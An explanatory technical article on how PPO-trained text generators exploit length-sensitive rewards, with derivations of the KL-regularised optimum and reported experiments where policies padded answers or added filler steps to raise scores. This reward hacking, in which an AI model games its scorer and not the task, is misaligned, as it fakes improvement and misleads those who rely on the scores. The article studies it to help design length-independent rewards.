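# How text generators trained with PPO exploit length, and how to build length-independent reward features

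## How a language model is trained to raise a text-quality score

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then usually adjust it with reinforcement learning. The model writes, a scoring rule gives each finished text a number, and a training algorithm makes texts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The best-known such algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

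The score is meant to measure quality, but many scores also vary with the length of the text, which the model controls. Training can therefore raise the score by making texts longer or shorter without improving the writing.

### Where a text gets its length

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the language model is a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Write x for the prompt, yₜ for the t-th token of the text y, and sₜ for everything that precedes that token, prompt included. The probability of a whole text of n tokens is a product:

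π(y | x) = π(y₁ | s₁) · π(y₂ | s₂) · … · π(yₙ | sₙ)

The vocabulary includes an *end token*, and *Large Language Models* (2026) describes the response as essentially complete once that token appears. The model can choose the end token at any step, so the token's probability determines how long texts run. If the probability is 1% at each step, texts average 100 tokens, counting the end token itself. If training lowers it to 0.5%, they average 200, even though no length setting has changed. Users typically also set a maximum length, as *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) points out, but this only cuts off texts that would run longer.

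A policy doesn't have to control the length of its output. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to continue book excerpts in a given style. Every continuation was exactly 24 tokens long, so the policy couldn't learn to write more or less.

### Two kinds of score

The *score* is the number that a finished text receives and that training uses as its reward. One way to get it is to measure several properties of the text, its *features*, and add them up with weights:

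r(x, y) = w₁f₁(y) + w₂f₂(y) + … + wₖfₖ(y)

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (*PoEM*, 2026) trained small models on 20 such features, singly and in mixtures of 2 to 16. The features include the share of distinct words, the Flesch reading-ease formula and the number of paragraphs with at least ten words. Because the features have different units, Hamidieh and colleagues subtracted each one's mean and divided by its standard deviation before mixing them. They calculated the means and standard deviations from 36,000 sample responses.

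In *RLDE* (2026), Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues used PPO to train a document editor whose policy picks edits instead of tokens. Their score weights gains in readability at 0.40, drops in perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model) at 0.35 and gains in grammar at 0.25. They subtract a penalty for lost meaning and another for any edit that leaves less than 80% of the paragraph, because deleting words can inflate readability. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) has a cruder grammar feature, 1 − 2·log(1 + e), where e is the raw number of errors that the checker LanguageTool finds. At the same error rate, a text twice as long has roughly twice the e. That score has a separate term for keeping length near the original.

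The alternative is a *reward model*, a second network that learns to score texts from human or machine judgements. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts. The more common set-up now compares two, and the Bradley-Terry formula connects scores to choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂))

The reward model is fitted by finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probability that people choose one answer over another depends only on the difference between the two scores. An answer has a 50% chance of being chosen if the scores are equal, 73% if it scores 1 point higher, and 88% if it scores 2 points higher. The formula doesn't account for why people chose as they did, so if they tended to prefer longer answers, the scores will reflect that preference. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues,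 2023) found reward-model scores that correlated strongly with length. If the score is a weighted sum of features, a developer can rewrite the feature that favours length, but a reward model has no separate feature to rewrite or remove.

### One step of PPO

Training aims at a high average score without too much change to the model:

J(π) = average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the *reference policy*, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's. The *KL penalty* is this divergence multiplied by β, which sets the penalty's strength.

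In the sampling step, the current policy writes texts for a batch of prompts. We call this policy π_old because the update will change it. Ziegler and colleagues used batches of 512 summaries or 1,024 continuations, and two million texts per run.

**Score, and charge the KL penalty.** It would be natural to expect the penalty at the end of the step. In the usual set-up for language models, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, it goes into the reward before anything else happens. Each token carries its own charge, and the last token also brings in the score:

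rₜ = −β · log[π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)], plus r(x, y) at the last token

When the policy gives a token twice the probability that the reference policy does, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.69β. When the policy gives a token less probability than the reference policy does, the penalty raises the reward slightly, but the average penalty over the policy's own texts is never negative. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty partly because a reward model is only reliable on texts like those it learned from. In their style tasks, the penalty also had to keep the writing coherent and on topic, since the people comparing texts looked only at style.

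**Compute advantages.** A high score alone doesn't say which tokens deserve the credit, or whether the prompt was just an easy one. PPO therefore trains a further network, the value network V, to predict from an unfinished text how much reward is still to come. The *advantage* Aₜ is how much better things went from token t onwards than V predicted:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

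Each δ is the prediction error at one token. The discount γ shrinks later rewards, but Ziegler and colleagues set it to 1, which leaves them unchanged. The other constant, λ, runs from 0 to 1 and controls how much the estimate relies on what actually happened later in the text rather than on V's next prediction. When both are 1, the sum simplifies to the reward collected from token t onwards minus V(sₜ). If V predicted 0.6 and the reward collected was 0.8, the advantage is +0.2.

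PPO computes an advantage for the end token, as it does for every other token. When texts that stop at a certain point score higher than V predicted, training makes stopping there more probable, whatever the reason for the higher score.

**Update.** Let ρₜ = π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_old(yₜ | sₜ), the factor by which the update has changed a token's probability. PPO adjusts the policy to maximise the clipped objective:

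L = average over tokens of min( ρₜAₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the band from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest edge of the band. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2. Suppose the end token had a 1% probability at some point in a text and a positive advantage. Raising the probability to 1.2% improves the objective, but raising it further gains nothing. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective only down to 0.8%. The objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms so that the unclipped term still applies when a ratio has moved in the wrong direction, and training can correct it.

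The algorithm makes several passes over the batch (four, for Ziegler and colleagues), and then the new policy generates another. Reusing a batch is risky if nothing limits how much the policy changes. On seven simulated robot tasks, with results scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Stale data and oversized updates are also a problem when training text generators.

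Why have a KL penalty as well as a clip? The clip measures change from the last batch only. If the end token's probability fell by a fifth in each of ten rounds, it would finish at about a tenth of where it began, with no single round out of bounds. The KL penalty measures from the fixed reference policy, so drift of that kind keeps getting more expensive. For a policy that could represent any distribution over texts, Hamidieh and colleagues give the exact optimum:

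π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

If β = 0.1 and the reference policy assigns equal probability to two texts, the optimal policy generates a text that scores 0.1 higher about 2.7 times as often as the other. A larger β brings this ratio closer to 1 but never below it, so the penalty can limit how much a mistaken score affects training but can't correct the mistake.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value network. GRPO samples several texts for the same prompt and gives every token in a text the same advantage, which is the text's score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. It also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. *OR Else* (2026) mentions a bias in the standard version of GRPO that can favour longer responses.

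### Reward exploitation

This training raises the score. Whether the text also improves depends on how well the score tracks quality on the texts the policy learns to write, which may be very different from the texts used to check the score. *Reward exploitation*, also called reward hacking or reward gaming, is a rise in the score without an improvement in what the score is meant to measure.

A small experiment by Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, shows how little it takes. They trained a classifier on a million Sudoku grids to recognise valid ones, and used its output as the reward for a model that completes half-finished grids. Five hundred of the grids carried a false "valid" label. Those 500 all ended in 7, and no other grid did. The classifier was right on 99.3% of its test set, which most people would call excellent. During training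 the reward climbed above 0.8 and about 85% of the completed grids came to end in 7, while the share of valid ones never reached 15%. (Their algorithm was a simpler relative of PPO; they argue that the choice of algorithm is a separate issue, and that seems right, since the fault lay in the reward.)

*Length exploitation* occurs when the score rises because the texts got longer or shorter, although the writing is no better. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), where a model had to name emotions, the answers grew into long lists because the metric did not penalize synonyms and every extra word was another chance of a match.

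### A running example and three terms

Imagine a developer who wants short explanatory texts, on why bread rises, for instance, and scores them like this:

score = variety + sentence quality − 0.1 × errors

Variety is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, which linguists call the type-token ratio ("tokens" here are running words). For sentence quality, another model scores each sentence from 0 to 1, and the feature is the average score. Errors is the number of errors a grammar checker finds. The weights are arbitrary, but the features are fairly ordinary. The type-token ratio is on Hamidieh and colleagues' list, and the raw error count appeared earlier in the machine-translation work.

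Now take two texts by the same careful writer, one four times as long as the other. The figures are invented.

| | 60-word text | 240-word text |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 45 | 132 |
| Variety | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Sentence quality | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Errors | 1 | 4 |
| **Score** | **1.35** | **0.85** |

A score or feature is *length-sensitive* if it changes with length when quality is fixed. This score is length-sensitive because it differs by half a point between the two texts. The error count is the clearest example, because the writer was equally careful in both texts but had more chances to make mistakes in the long one.

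A feature is *length-normalised* if its formula divides by length. One example is errors per 100 words, which comes to 1.7 for both texts. Dividing by length helps, but it doesn't always remove the effect of length. Variety is also length-normalised, and it still dropped from 0.75 to 0.55. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) finds that in long texts the ratio falls as a power of length, because new words appear less and less often as a text goes on. Even with errors per 100 words, a short text is far more likely to get a perfect score. If errors occur at random, once in 60 words on average, about 36% of 60-word texts contain none, compared with fewer than 2% of 240-word texts, although the average error rate is the same at both lengths.

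A feature is *length-independent* if, for texts of equal quality, its values have the same distribution at every length. One example is the type-token ratio of a 50-word stretch picked at random from the text. If the writing is much the same throughout, this ratio has the same distribution whether the text has 60 words or 240. The moving-average type-token ratio, which *Automatic Identification of Alzheimer's Disease using Lexical Features extracted from Language Samples* (2023) describes and *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* (2026) also discusses, comes close to meeting the definition. It is the average of the ratios in a fixed-size window that moves along the text one word at a time. It falls slightly short because a 50-word window has 11 positions in a 60-word text and 191 in a 240-word text, so the averages for longer texts vary less around the same mean.

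## Why optimisation changes length when the score depends on it

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each text's reference probability by exp(r/β). It follows that as β falls and the penalty weakens, mean length rises if longer texts score higher, on average, among the texts the policy currently writes, and falls if they score lower.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt, so that x can drop out of the notation. Moving a little probability from one text to another changes both the average score and the KL penalty. At the optimum no such move helps, so the score minus the marginal cost of extra probability must be the same for every text:

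r(y) − β · log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] = c

Solving for π* gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The normaliser Z is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference policy's texts. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the result with a Lagrange multiplier. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves the result without calculus and traces its history. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

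Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, because the change in Z cancels it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every score by 5 has the same effect as dividing β by 5. A value of β therefore means little without knowing the scale of the score.

### How fast length changes

Write η for 1/β, so that a larger η means a weaker penalty, and π_η for the optimal policy at that setting. Its logarithm is

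log π_η(y) = log π_ref(y) + η · r(y) − log Z

Now increase η slightly. The first term stays put, the second grows at the rate r(y), and log Z grows at the rate r̄, the mean score under π_η. A text's log-probability therefore changes at the rate r(y) − r̄. Texts that score above the current average gain probability and the others lose it. Weighting each text's change in probability by its length L(y) and adding up gives

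rate of change of mean length = Σ π_η(y) · (r(y) − r̄) · L(y) = Cov(L, r)

This is the covariance of length and score over the texts that π_η generates. If it is positive, longer-than-average texts tend to score above average, and mean length rises as the penalty weakens. If it is negative, mean length falls. If it is zero, mean length isn't changing at that value of η, though it may change at other values. The formula has no term for quality, so a positive covariance increases mean length whether longer texts score higher because they explain more or because the scorer rewards length itself.

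The same derivation works for any other property of a text. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses it for the amount of probability that moves into a set of hard cases. If we replace length with the score, the covariance becomes the variance of the score, which can't be negative, so the mean score never falls as the penalty weakens. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) shows that the divergence from the starting policy grows at a rate of η times that variance. Once all the texts a policy writes get the same score, the variance is zero and weakening the penalty further doesn't change the policy.

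Suppose a text of 100 tokens and a text of 200 tokens are equally likely at first, and they score 1 and 2.

| β | Probability of the long text | Mean length | Tokens gained per unit of 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.50 | 150 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 173 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 199 | 0.7 |

The last column is the covariance, which shrinks because a policy that nearly always writes the long text has little variation in length left. The covariance is zero when every text has the same length, as with Ziegler and colleagues' 24-token continuations.

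*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the total change as well as the rate. The paper is about agreement with a user's false beliefs, but its theorem covers any bounded property, including length when there is a maximum. The change in mean length from the reference policy to the optimum is the covariance of length and exp(r/β) under the reference policy, divided by Z. For the two texts at β = 1, this is 116.8 / 5.05, or 23 tokens, which agrees with the table.

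For the bread explanations, the covariance between score and length is negative. The 60-word text scored 1.35 and the 240-word text 0.85, so if both were equally likely at first, the mean length would fall from 150 words to 128 at β = 1, and to 61 at β = 0.1. Covariances add up across the features of a weighted score, so we can trace the pressure towards shorter text to each feature. The drop in variety accounts for 0.2 of the 0.5-point gap, and the error count for 0.3.

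### The decision to stop

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that in classic reinforcement learning, the environment usually decides when an episode ends. A language model can instead stop or continue after every sentence. The conditions that make continuing worthwhile depend on whether the score is a sum or an average.

Say that the score is a sum with one term per sentence. Stopping keeps the total as it is, and another sentence adds its own term. If every further sentence has a positive expected term, the highest-scoring plan is never to stop. If every further sentence has a negative one, the best plan is to stop at once. (With mixed signs, a poor sentence can be worth writing for the sake of what follows it.)

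The KL penalty weakens this rule, but it may not keep length bounded when β is small. Suppose the reference policy stops after each sentence with probability 10%, so its texts average 10 sentences, and each sentence adds 0.05 to the score. The optimal policy averages 19 sentences at β = 1 and 187 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.4, the factor exp(r/β) grows faster with length than the reference probability shrinks, so Z is infinite, no optimal policy exists, and only the maximum length limits the text. If each sentence instead subtracts 0.05, the average at β = 0.5 is about 5 sentences.

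When per-sentence scores are summed, the zero point of the scale determines whether another sentence raises or lowers the total. If a judge rates sentences from 0 to 1, any sentence rated above 0 raises the total, even a bad one rated 0.1. If we subtract 0.8 from each rating, a decent sentence rated 0.7 lowers the total by 0.1. The subtraction doesn't change the ranking of texts with the same number of sentences, but it reverses the incentive to add a sentence like this one.

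In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a small model on mathematics problems, with a reward for each reasoning step as well as for a correct answer. In one sample solution, the sensible steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Filler steps, such as the single word "nothing", received much lower scores of 0.12 to 0.20. Because these scores were still positive, each filler step raised the total, which reached 146.

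In machine translation, each added word lowers the usual score, which is the sum of the words' log-probabilities, all of them negative. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) observes that searching for a high score therefore favours shorter output. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched exhaustively for the best-scoring translation of each of 2,169 sentences, and for 51.8% of them it was an empty translation. They used no reinforcement learning, so the result clearly shows that the fault lies in the score. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) lists adding a constant for each word as one remedy, which again shifts the zero point.

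Research on robots and simulated agents has found that rewards with a constant sign can change how long an episode lasts. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) examined agents that learn a reward from expert demonstrations. If the reward is always positive, an agent can score higher by moving in loops than by finishing the task. If it is always negative, the agent tends to end the episode early. In the paper's smallest example, the expert reaches the goal in two steps. The direct route would beat a detour only if the first step earned less than about 2% of what the last step earns, but under the learned reward it earns about 63%. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for the problem with two tasks, one that gives +1 at every step and one that gives −1.

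Now let the score be an average. If n sentences have an average of A and the next one scores g, then

new average = A + (g − A) / (n + 1)

When the score is an average over sentences, adding a sentence is worthwhile only if its expected score is higher than the average so far. After five sentences that average 0.8, adding one rated 0.7 raises the sum from 4.0 to 4.7 but lowers the average from 0.80 to 0.78. Padding therefore no longer works, but a policy can still gain by stopping early when its first sentences happen to score well.

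The type-token ratio is also an average, with each new word counted as 1 and each repeat as 0. In the running example, the ratio was 0.75 after 60 words, but only 87 of the next 180 words (48%) were new. Because new words become rarer as a text grows, the next word's chance of being new is nearly always lower than the average so far, so stopping nearly always gives a higher expected score than continuing. A raw count of distinct words has the opposite problem, since it never falls as the text grows and so favours longer texts.

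Dividing the score by length doesn't guarantee good text either. On about half of their test set, Stahlberg and Byrne found that exhaustive search produced translations 74% as long as the human ones, and 103% as long when they divided the score by length. The division raised BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, from 27.2 to 36.4, but ordinary approximate search had reached 37.0 without it.

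Some developers use the minimum step reward instead of the sum, so adding a step can never raise the score. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that training with summed step rewards collapsed by training step 25, while training with the minimum lasted much longer. When step rewards were the only signal, training with the minimum also failed, around training step 270, as the model began to reply "Thank you" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the scorer, which rates each step without information about whether anything follows. That explanation seems right but incomplete, because the minimum also never rewards making a short reply longer.

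### Zero correlation and independence

Training changes which texts the policy writes, so the covariance between score and length among those texts can change too. If a developer samples texts from the reference policy and finds no correlation between score and length, that result only describes the start of training and doesn't show that length is safe later.

Three equally likely texts are enough to show it:

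| Length in tokens | Score | Probability at the start | Probability at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 300 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.88 |

At the start, the covariance between length and score is exactly zero and the mean length is 267 tokens. The mean is 271 at β = 1 and 364 at β = 0.1. In the initial covariance, the low score of the 300-token text offset the higher score of the longest text. Training removes the low-scoring text, and among the texts that remain, longer ones score higher.

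Rare texts can do the same without warning. Suppose one text in a million scores 2 points more than the rest. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies its odds by e²⁰, about 485 million, and writes it 99.8% of the time. A check on 10,000 sampled texts has a 1% chance of including it, but a training run that samples two million, like those of Ziegler and colleagues, would produce it about twice on average even if its probability never rose. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about sycophancy. A behaviour can become rarer under a strong penalty and more common under a weak one, because the exponential gives more weight to the highest scores as the penalty weakens.

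Lamparth and colleagues define a score's reliance on length as a statistic of the score together with a particular collection of texts. Measured on the trained policy's texts, it generally comes out different. (They also prove a general theorem about checks made before training, which matters most for scores that nobody can rewrite.)

Independence is a stronger condition, and it survives training. Group the texts by length, and the formula for the optimal policy becomes

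π*(length n) = π_ref(length n) · [average of exp(r/β) among texts of length n] / Z

If scores have the same distribution at every length, the average in brackets equals Z at every length, so optimisation leaves the distribution of lengths unchanged for every β. Equal mean scores at every length wouldn't be enough, because a wider spread of scores raises the average of exp(r/β). Shapira and colleagues give the version for two groups of texts, where the group with the larger average of exp(r/β) gains probability.

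Length-independence, as defined earlier, requires score and length to be independent only among texts of equal quality. If this holds for the reference policy's texts of a given quality, multiplying their probabilities by exp(r/β) keeps score and length independent in that group and doesn't change its distribution of lengths. Mean length across all texts can still change, but only because the mix of qualities changes. If the better explanations of why bread rises happen to be longer, training will lengthen the texts, which is the desired result.

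### Why length is easy to exploit

Length depends on the probability of one token, the end token, while better writing requires changes to many choices, so the KL penalty for changing length is smaller. Suppose the end token has a probability of 1% at every step. Halving that probability doubles the mean length but produces a KL divergence of only about 0.31 per text. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.031 points, so doubling the length is worthwhile if it raises the score by more than that.

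A text might have 20 places where one of two wordings is better, with a reference policy that picks the better one half the time. Always picking it gives a divergence of 20 × 0.69, or 13.9. The penalty is then 1.39 points, about 45 times the penalty for the change in length. These numbers are invented, and a real policy could improve only some of the 20 places. But the gap is wide enough that if the score favours length even slightly, changing length can be the lowest-penalty way to raise it.

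A change in length is probably also the easiest change to learn. The end token is the same for every prompt, so the model can learn whether stopping later raises the score from texts about bread and texts about tax law alike. Learning better wording for a sentence about yeast helps little with other topics.

### Where a real training run departs from the formula

The derivation compares optimal policies at different penalties. A PPO run has one penalty, and it starts at the reference policy and moves towards the optimum using noisy batches. Shapira and colleagues describe PPO as approximating the formula when it runs close to convergence with a flexible enough model, but Hamidieh and colleagues caution that with finite models and imperfect optimisation, training may not reach the optimum.

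*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) shows that a policy's shortfall in the training objective equals β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. At β = 0.1, a shortfall of only 0.01 means a divergence of 0.1. A policy with that divergence could write the longer of two texts 72% of the time when the optimal policy would write it 50% of the time. If the texts were 100 and 200 tokens long, the mean length would be off by 22 tokens. The formula for the optimal policy is therefore a better guide to the direction of change than to the final length.

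The direction also holds for single batches, at least for one algorithm. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of GRPO that weights all tokens equally. In a complete answer, one token is a decision to stop and every other token is a decision to continue. The net pressure to lengthen is the sum of the advantages of the decisions to continue minus the sum for the decisions to stop. For a group of answers to one prompt, this equals the sum of each answer's advantage times its length. Because the advantages are standardised scores, that sum is the number of answers times the group's covariance of score and length, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. When the score only marks answers right or wrong, the pressure is towards longer answers exactly when the right ones are longer on average.

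The formula has a separate Z for each prompt because a policy can't move probability from the answers to one prompt to the answers to another. The change in length therefore depends on the covariance between length and score among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. A correlation calculated over all texts together can miss this relationship. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens that score 1 and 2, and a harder prompt has answers of 200 and 300 tokens that score 0 and 1. Length and score are uncorrelated over the four texts, even though the longer answer to each prompt scores one point more.

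Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method for removing length bias from reward models. On a set of open-ended instructions, the method cut the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models then had negative correlations, meaning that shorter answers tended to score higher. Three of those correlations were stronger than before the correction.

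Whether training makes answers longer or shorter can also depend on which prompts are in the training set. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the same vision-language model, trained with the same algorithm, wrote longer answers when the data included a set of mathematics problems and much shorter ones without it. The paper suggests this happens because the data determine whether long or short answers are more often correct. Since a single network answers all the prompts, a lower end-token probability learned on mathematics may well lengthen answers to questions where extra length does not raise the score.

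## Experiments in which PPO lengthened or shortened text to raise its score

By 2023 several teams had reported that language models write longer answers after reinforcement learning for helpfulness, but most researchers had overlooked or dismissed the increase. In October 2023 Singhal and colleagues examined how much of the improvement came from length alone. Length accounted for most of the gain in score on two of their three datasets.

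### Three datasets and longer answers

Each dataset consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer marked as preferred. WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of answers to general questions, and human raters chose the preferred ones. Stack has 100,000 pairs from the technical question site StackExchange, where the answer with more upvotes is preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, one of them under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", so no person compared them.

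Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset. They then ran PPO for 150 to 200 steps on a LLaMA-7B model already fine-tuned on example answers. The KL penalty coefficient β was 0.04.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of score and length within sets of eight answers | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
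| Mean length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |

The evaluation cut answers off at about 256 tokens, and nearly every Stack answer after PPO reached that limit. Without it, answers would probably have grown longer.

For one WebGPT prompt, the model had to say which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. Before PPO it wrongly picked paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO it correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails, then added another hundred words explaining why a magnet can't sort glass, cups, or sand and salt. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the model gave one sentence about muscle memory before PPO. After PPO it wrote a long paragraph that mentioned medication and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

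The correlations are surprisingly high, given that the longer answer wins only 56% to 63% of the time. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the two scores in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the reward model was learning very little from them. Where it did become confident, it usually favored the longer answer, both when it agreed with the raters and when it didn't. Length was one of the few patterns it could learn, and it applied that pattern far more consistently than the raters had. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between score and length for a standard Bradley-Terry reward model whose training data contained no explicit preference for long answers.

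### How much of the gain came from length

To separate the effect of length from the effects of other changes, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared scores before and after PPO within each band. Scores would rise within the bands if PPO had taught the model to write better answers of the same length. If PPO had only taught the model to write more, scores within the bands would stay the same and answers would move into the higher-scoring bands.

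Write p(b) for the share of answers in band b and r(b) for their mean score, with a bar for the average of the values before and after. The total gain then splits exactly in two:

gain = Σ p̄(b) · [r_after(b) − r_before(b)] + Σ r̄(b) · [p_after(b) − p_before(b)]

The first sum is the gain within length bands, and the second is the gain from moving between them. In an invented example with two bands, 80% of answers are short and score 0 before training, while 20% are long and score 1. After training, 20% are short and score 0.1, while 80% are long and score 1.1. The mean score rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Of that 0.7-point gain, 0.1 comes from better scores at a given length and 0.6 from writing more long answers.

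| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in score | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length bands | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain from the change in length | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| The same share with a higher KL penalty | 85% | 44% | 81% |

On WebGPT, PPO raised the score almost entirely by writing longer text. The higher KL penalty cut the total gain from 0.82 to 0.20, but most of that 0.20 still came from length, as one would expect if length is the easiest thing to change.

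PPO seems to rely less on length on Stack, partly because the answers were already near the length limit before training, so lengthening them could add little to the score. Singhal and colleagues also suspect that other features earn more reward on technical questions.

A score gain from length isn't necessarily length exploitation, since raters may have good reasons to prefer longer answers. The band analysis measures how the score rose, but the answers have to be judged separately to determine whether they improved. The analysis also can't compare scores in a length band where only one of the two models wrote anything, which is a problem when training moves nearly all the text to new lengths.

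### Attempts to hold length down

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO:

- They raised β from 0.04 to 0.12. Anything higher stopped training from converging.
- They rescaled the scores, subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation.
- They left out long answers, replacing any answer over a length threshold with another from the same batch, so that no update would encourage it.
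- They added a length penalty, which took more off the score the longer the answer was.

Twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, judged the results by comparing pairs of answers. The percentages below are win rates against standard PPO, so 50% means the two methods did equally well.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 100 tokens, 42% | 203 tokens, 42% | 59 tokens, 37% |
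| Standard PPO | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Higher KL penalty | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
| Rescaled scores | 128 tokens, 49% | 249 tokens, 46% | 82 tokens, 41% |
| Long answers left out | 127 tokens, 48% | failed to train | failed to train |
| Length penalty | failed to train | failed to train | 72 tokens, 44% |

None of these measures brought length back to its starting level, and all of them lowered the final score. The paper's clearest case of length exploitation is WebGPT. With rescaled scores, the answers averaged 128 tokens instead of 230 and scored 0.3 points lower on the reward model, but the language models used as judges rated them about as highly. Such judges often favour long answers, so the near-tie is stronger evidence that the extra length added little.

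Rescaling may not be a separate remedy. The standard deviation hardly changed during training, so dividing by it amounted to changing β. On WebGPT, the rescaled run and the run with the higher penalty had almost the same length and the same score.

Changing the reward model's training data worked better on some datasets. One change was to discard preference pairs until, at each length difference, the longer answer won as often as it lost. On Stack, this lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO then produced answers shorter than the starting model's, and they won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data picked the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, too close to chance to be worth using for PPO. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

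Another change added mismatched pairs, in which a rejected answer to the right question counts as better than a good answer to a different question. This lowered the correlation on all three datasets without hurting accuracy, but it did not reliably shorten the answers. On RLCD the correlation dropped from 0.67 to 0.43, yet the answers averaged 112 tokens, compared with 94 under standard PPO. On Stack the answers won 58% of comparisons but still averaged 256 tokens. The last change kept only the half of the pairs on which the reward model had middling confidence. It reduced accuracy on every dataset and never beat standard PPO.

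A weaker correlation before training clearly doesn't guarantee less growth during it. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, provide another example. They ran PPO on three models of about seven billion parameters, each with its own reward model:

| Model | Correlation of score and length | Mean length before and after PPO | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.39 | 502 → 513 | 2% |
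| LLaMA | 0.28 | 468 → 503 | 7% |
| Alpaca | 0.18 | 513 → 689 | 34% |

The order is reversed. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and these correlations pool answers to different prompts, which can hide the relationship that affects PPO. Shen and colleagues also compared PPO with and without a KL penalty on a summarisation task. Summaries averaged 51 tokens with the penalty (β = 0.05) and 220 without it (β = 0), and GPT-4 picked the shorter ones 58% of the time.

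### Length as the only reward

If length accounts for so much of the gain, how far would PPO get with nothing else to go on? Singhal and colleagues threw out the reward model and used this score:

r(y) = 1 − |L(y)/N − 1|

L(y) is the length of the answer and N is the target length: 156 tokens on WebGPT, 200 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. The score is highest when the answer is N tokens long and does not depend on the answer's content. All variants but one kept the KL penalty. Another comparison used the longest of eight answers sampled from the model before PPO. Win rates here are also measured against that model.

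| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| PPO on length alone | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| PPO on length alone, no KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of eight answers | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

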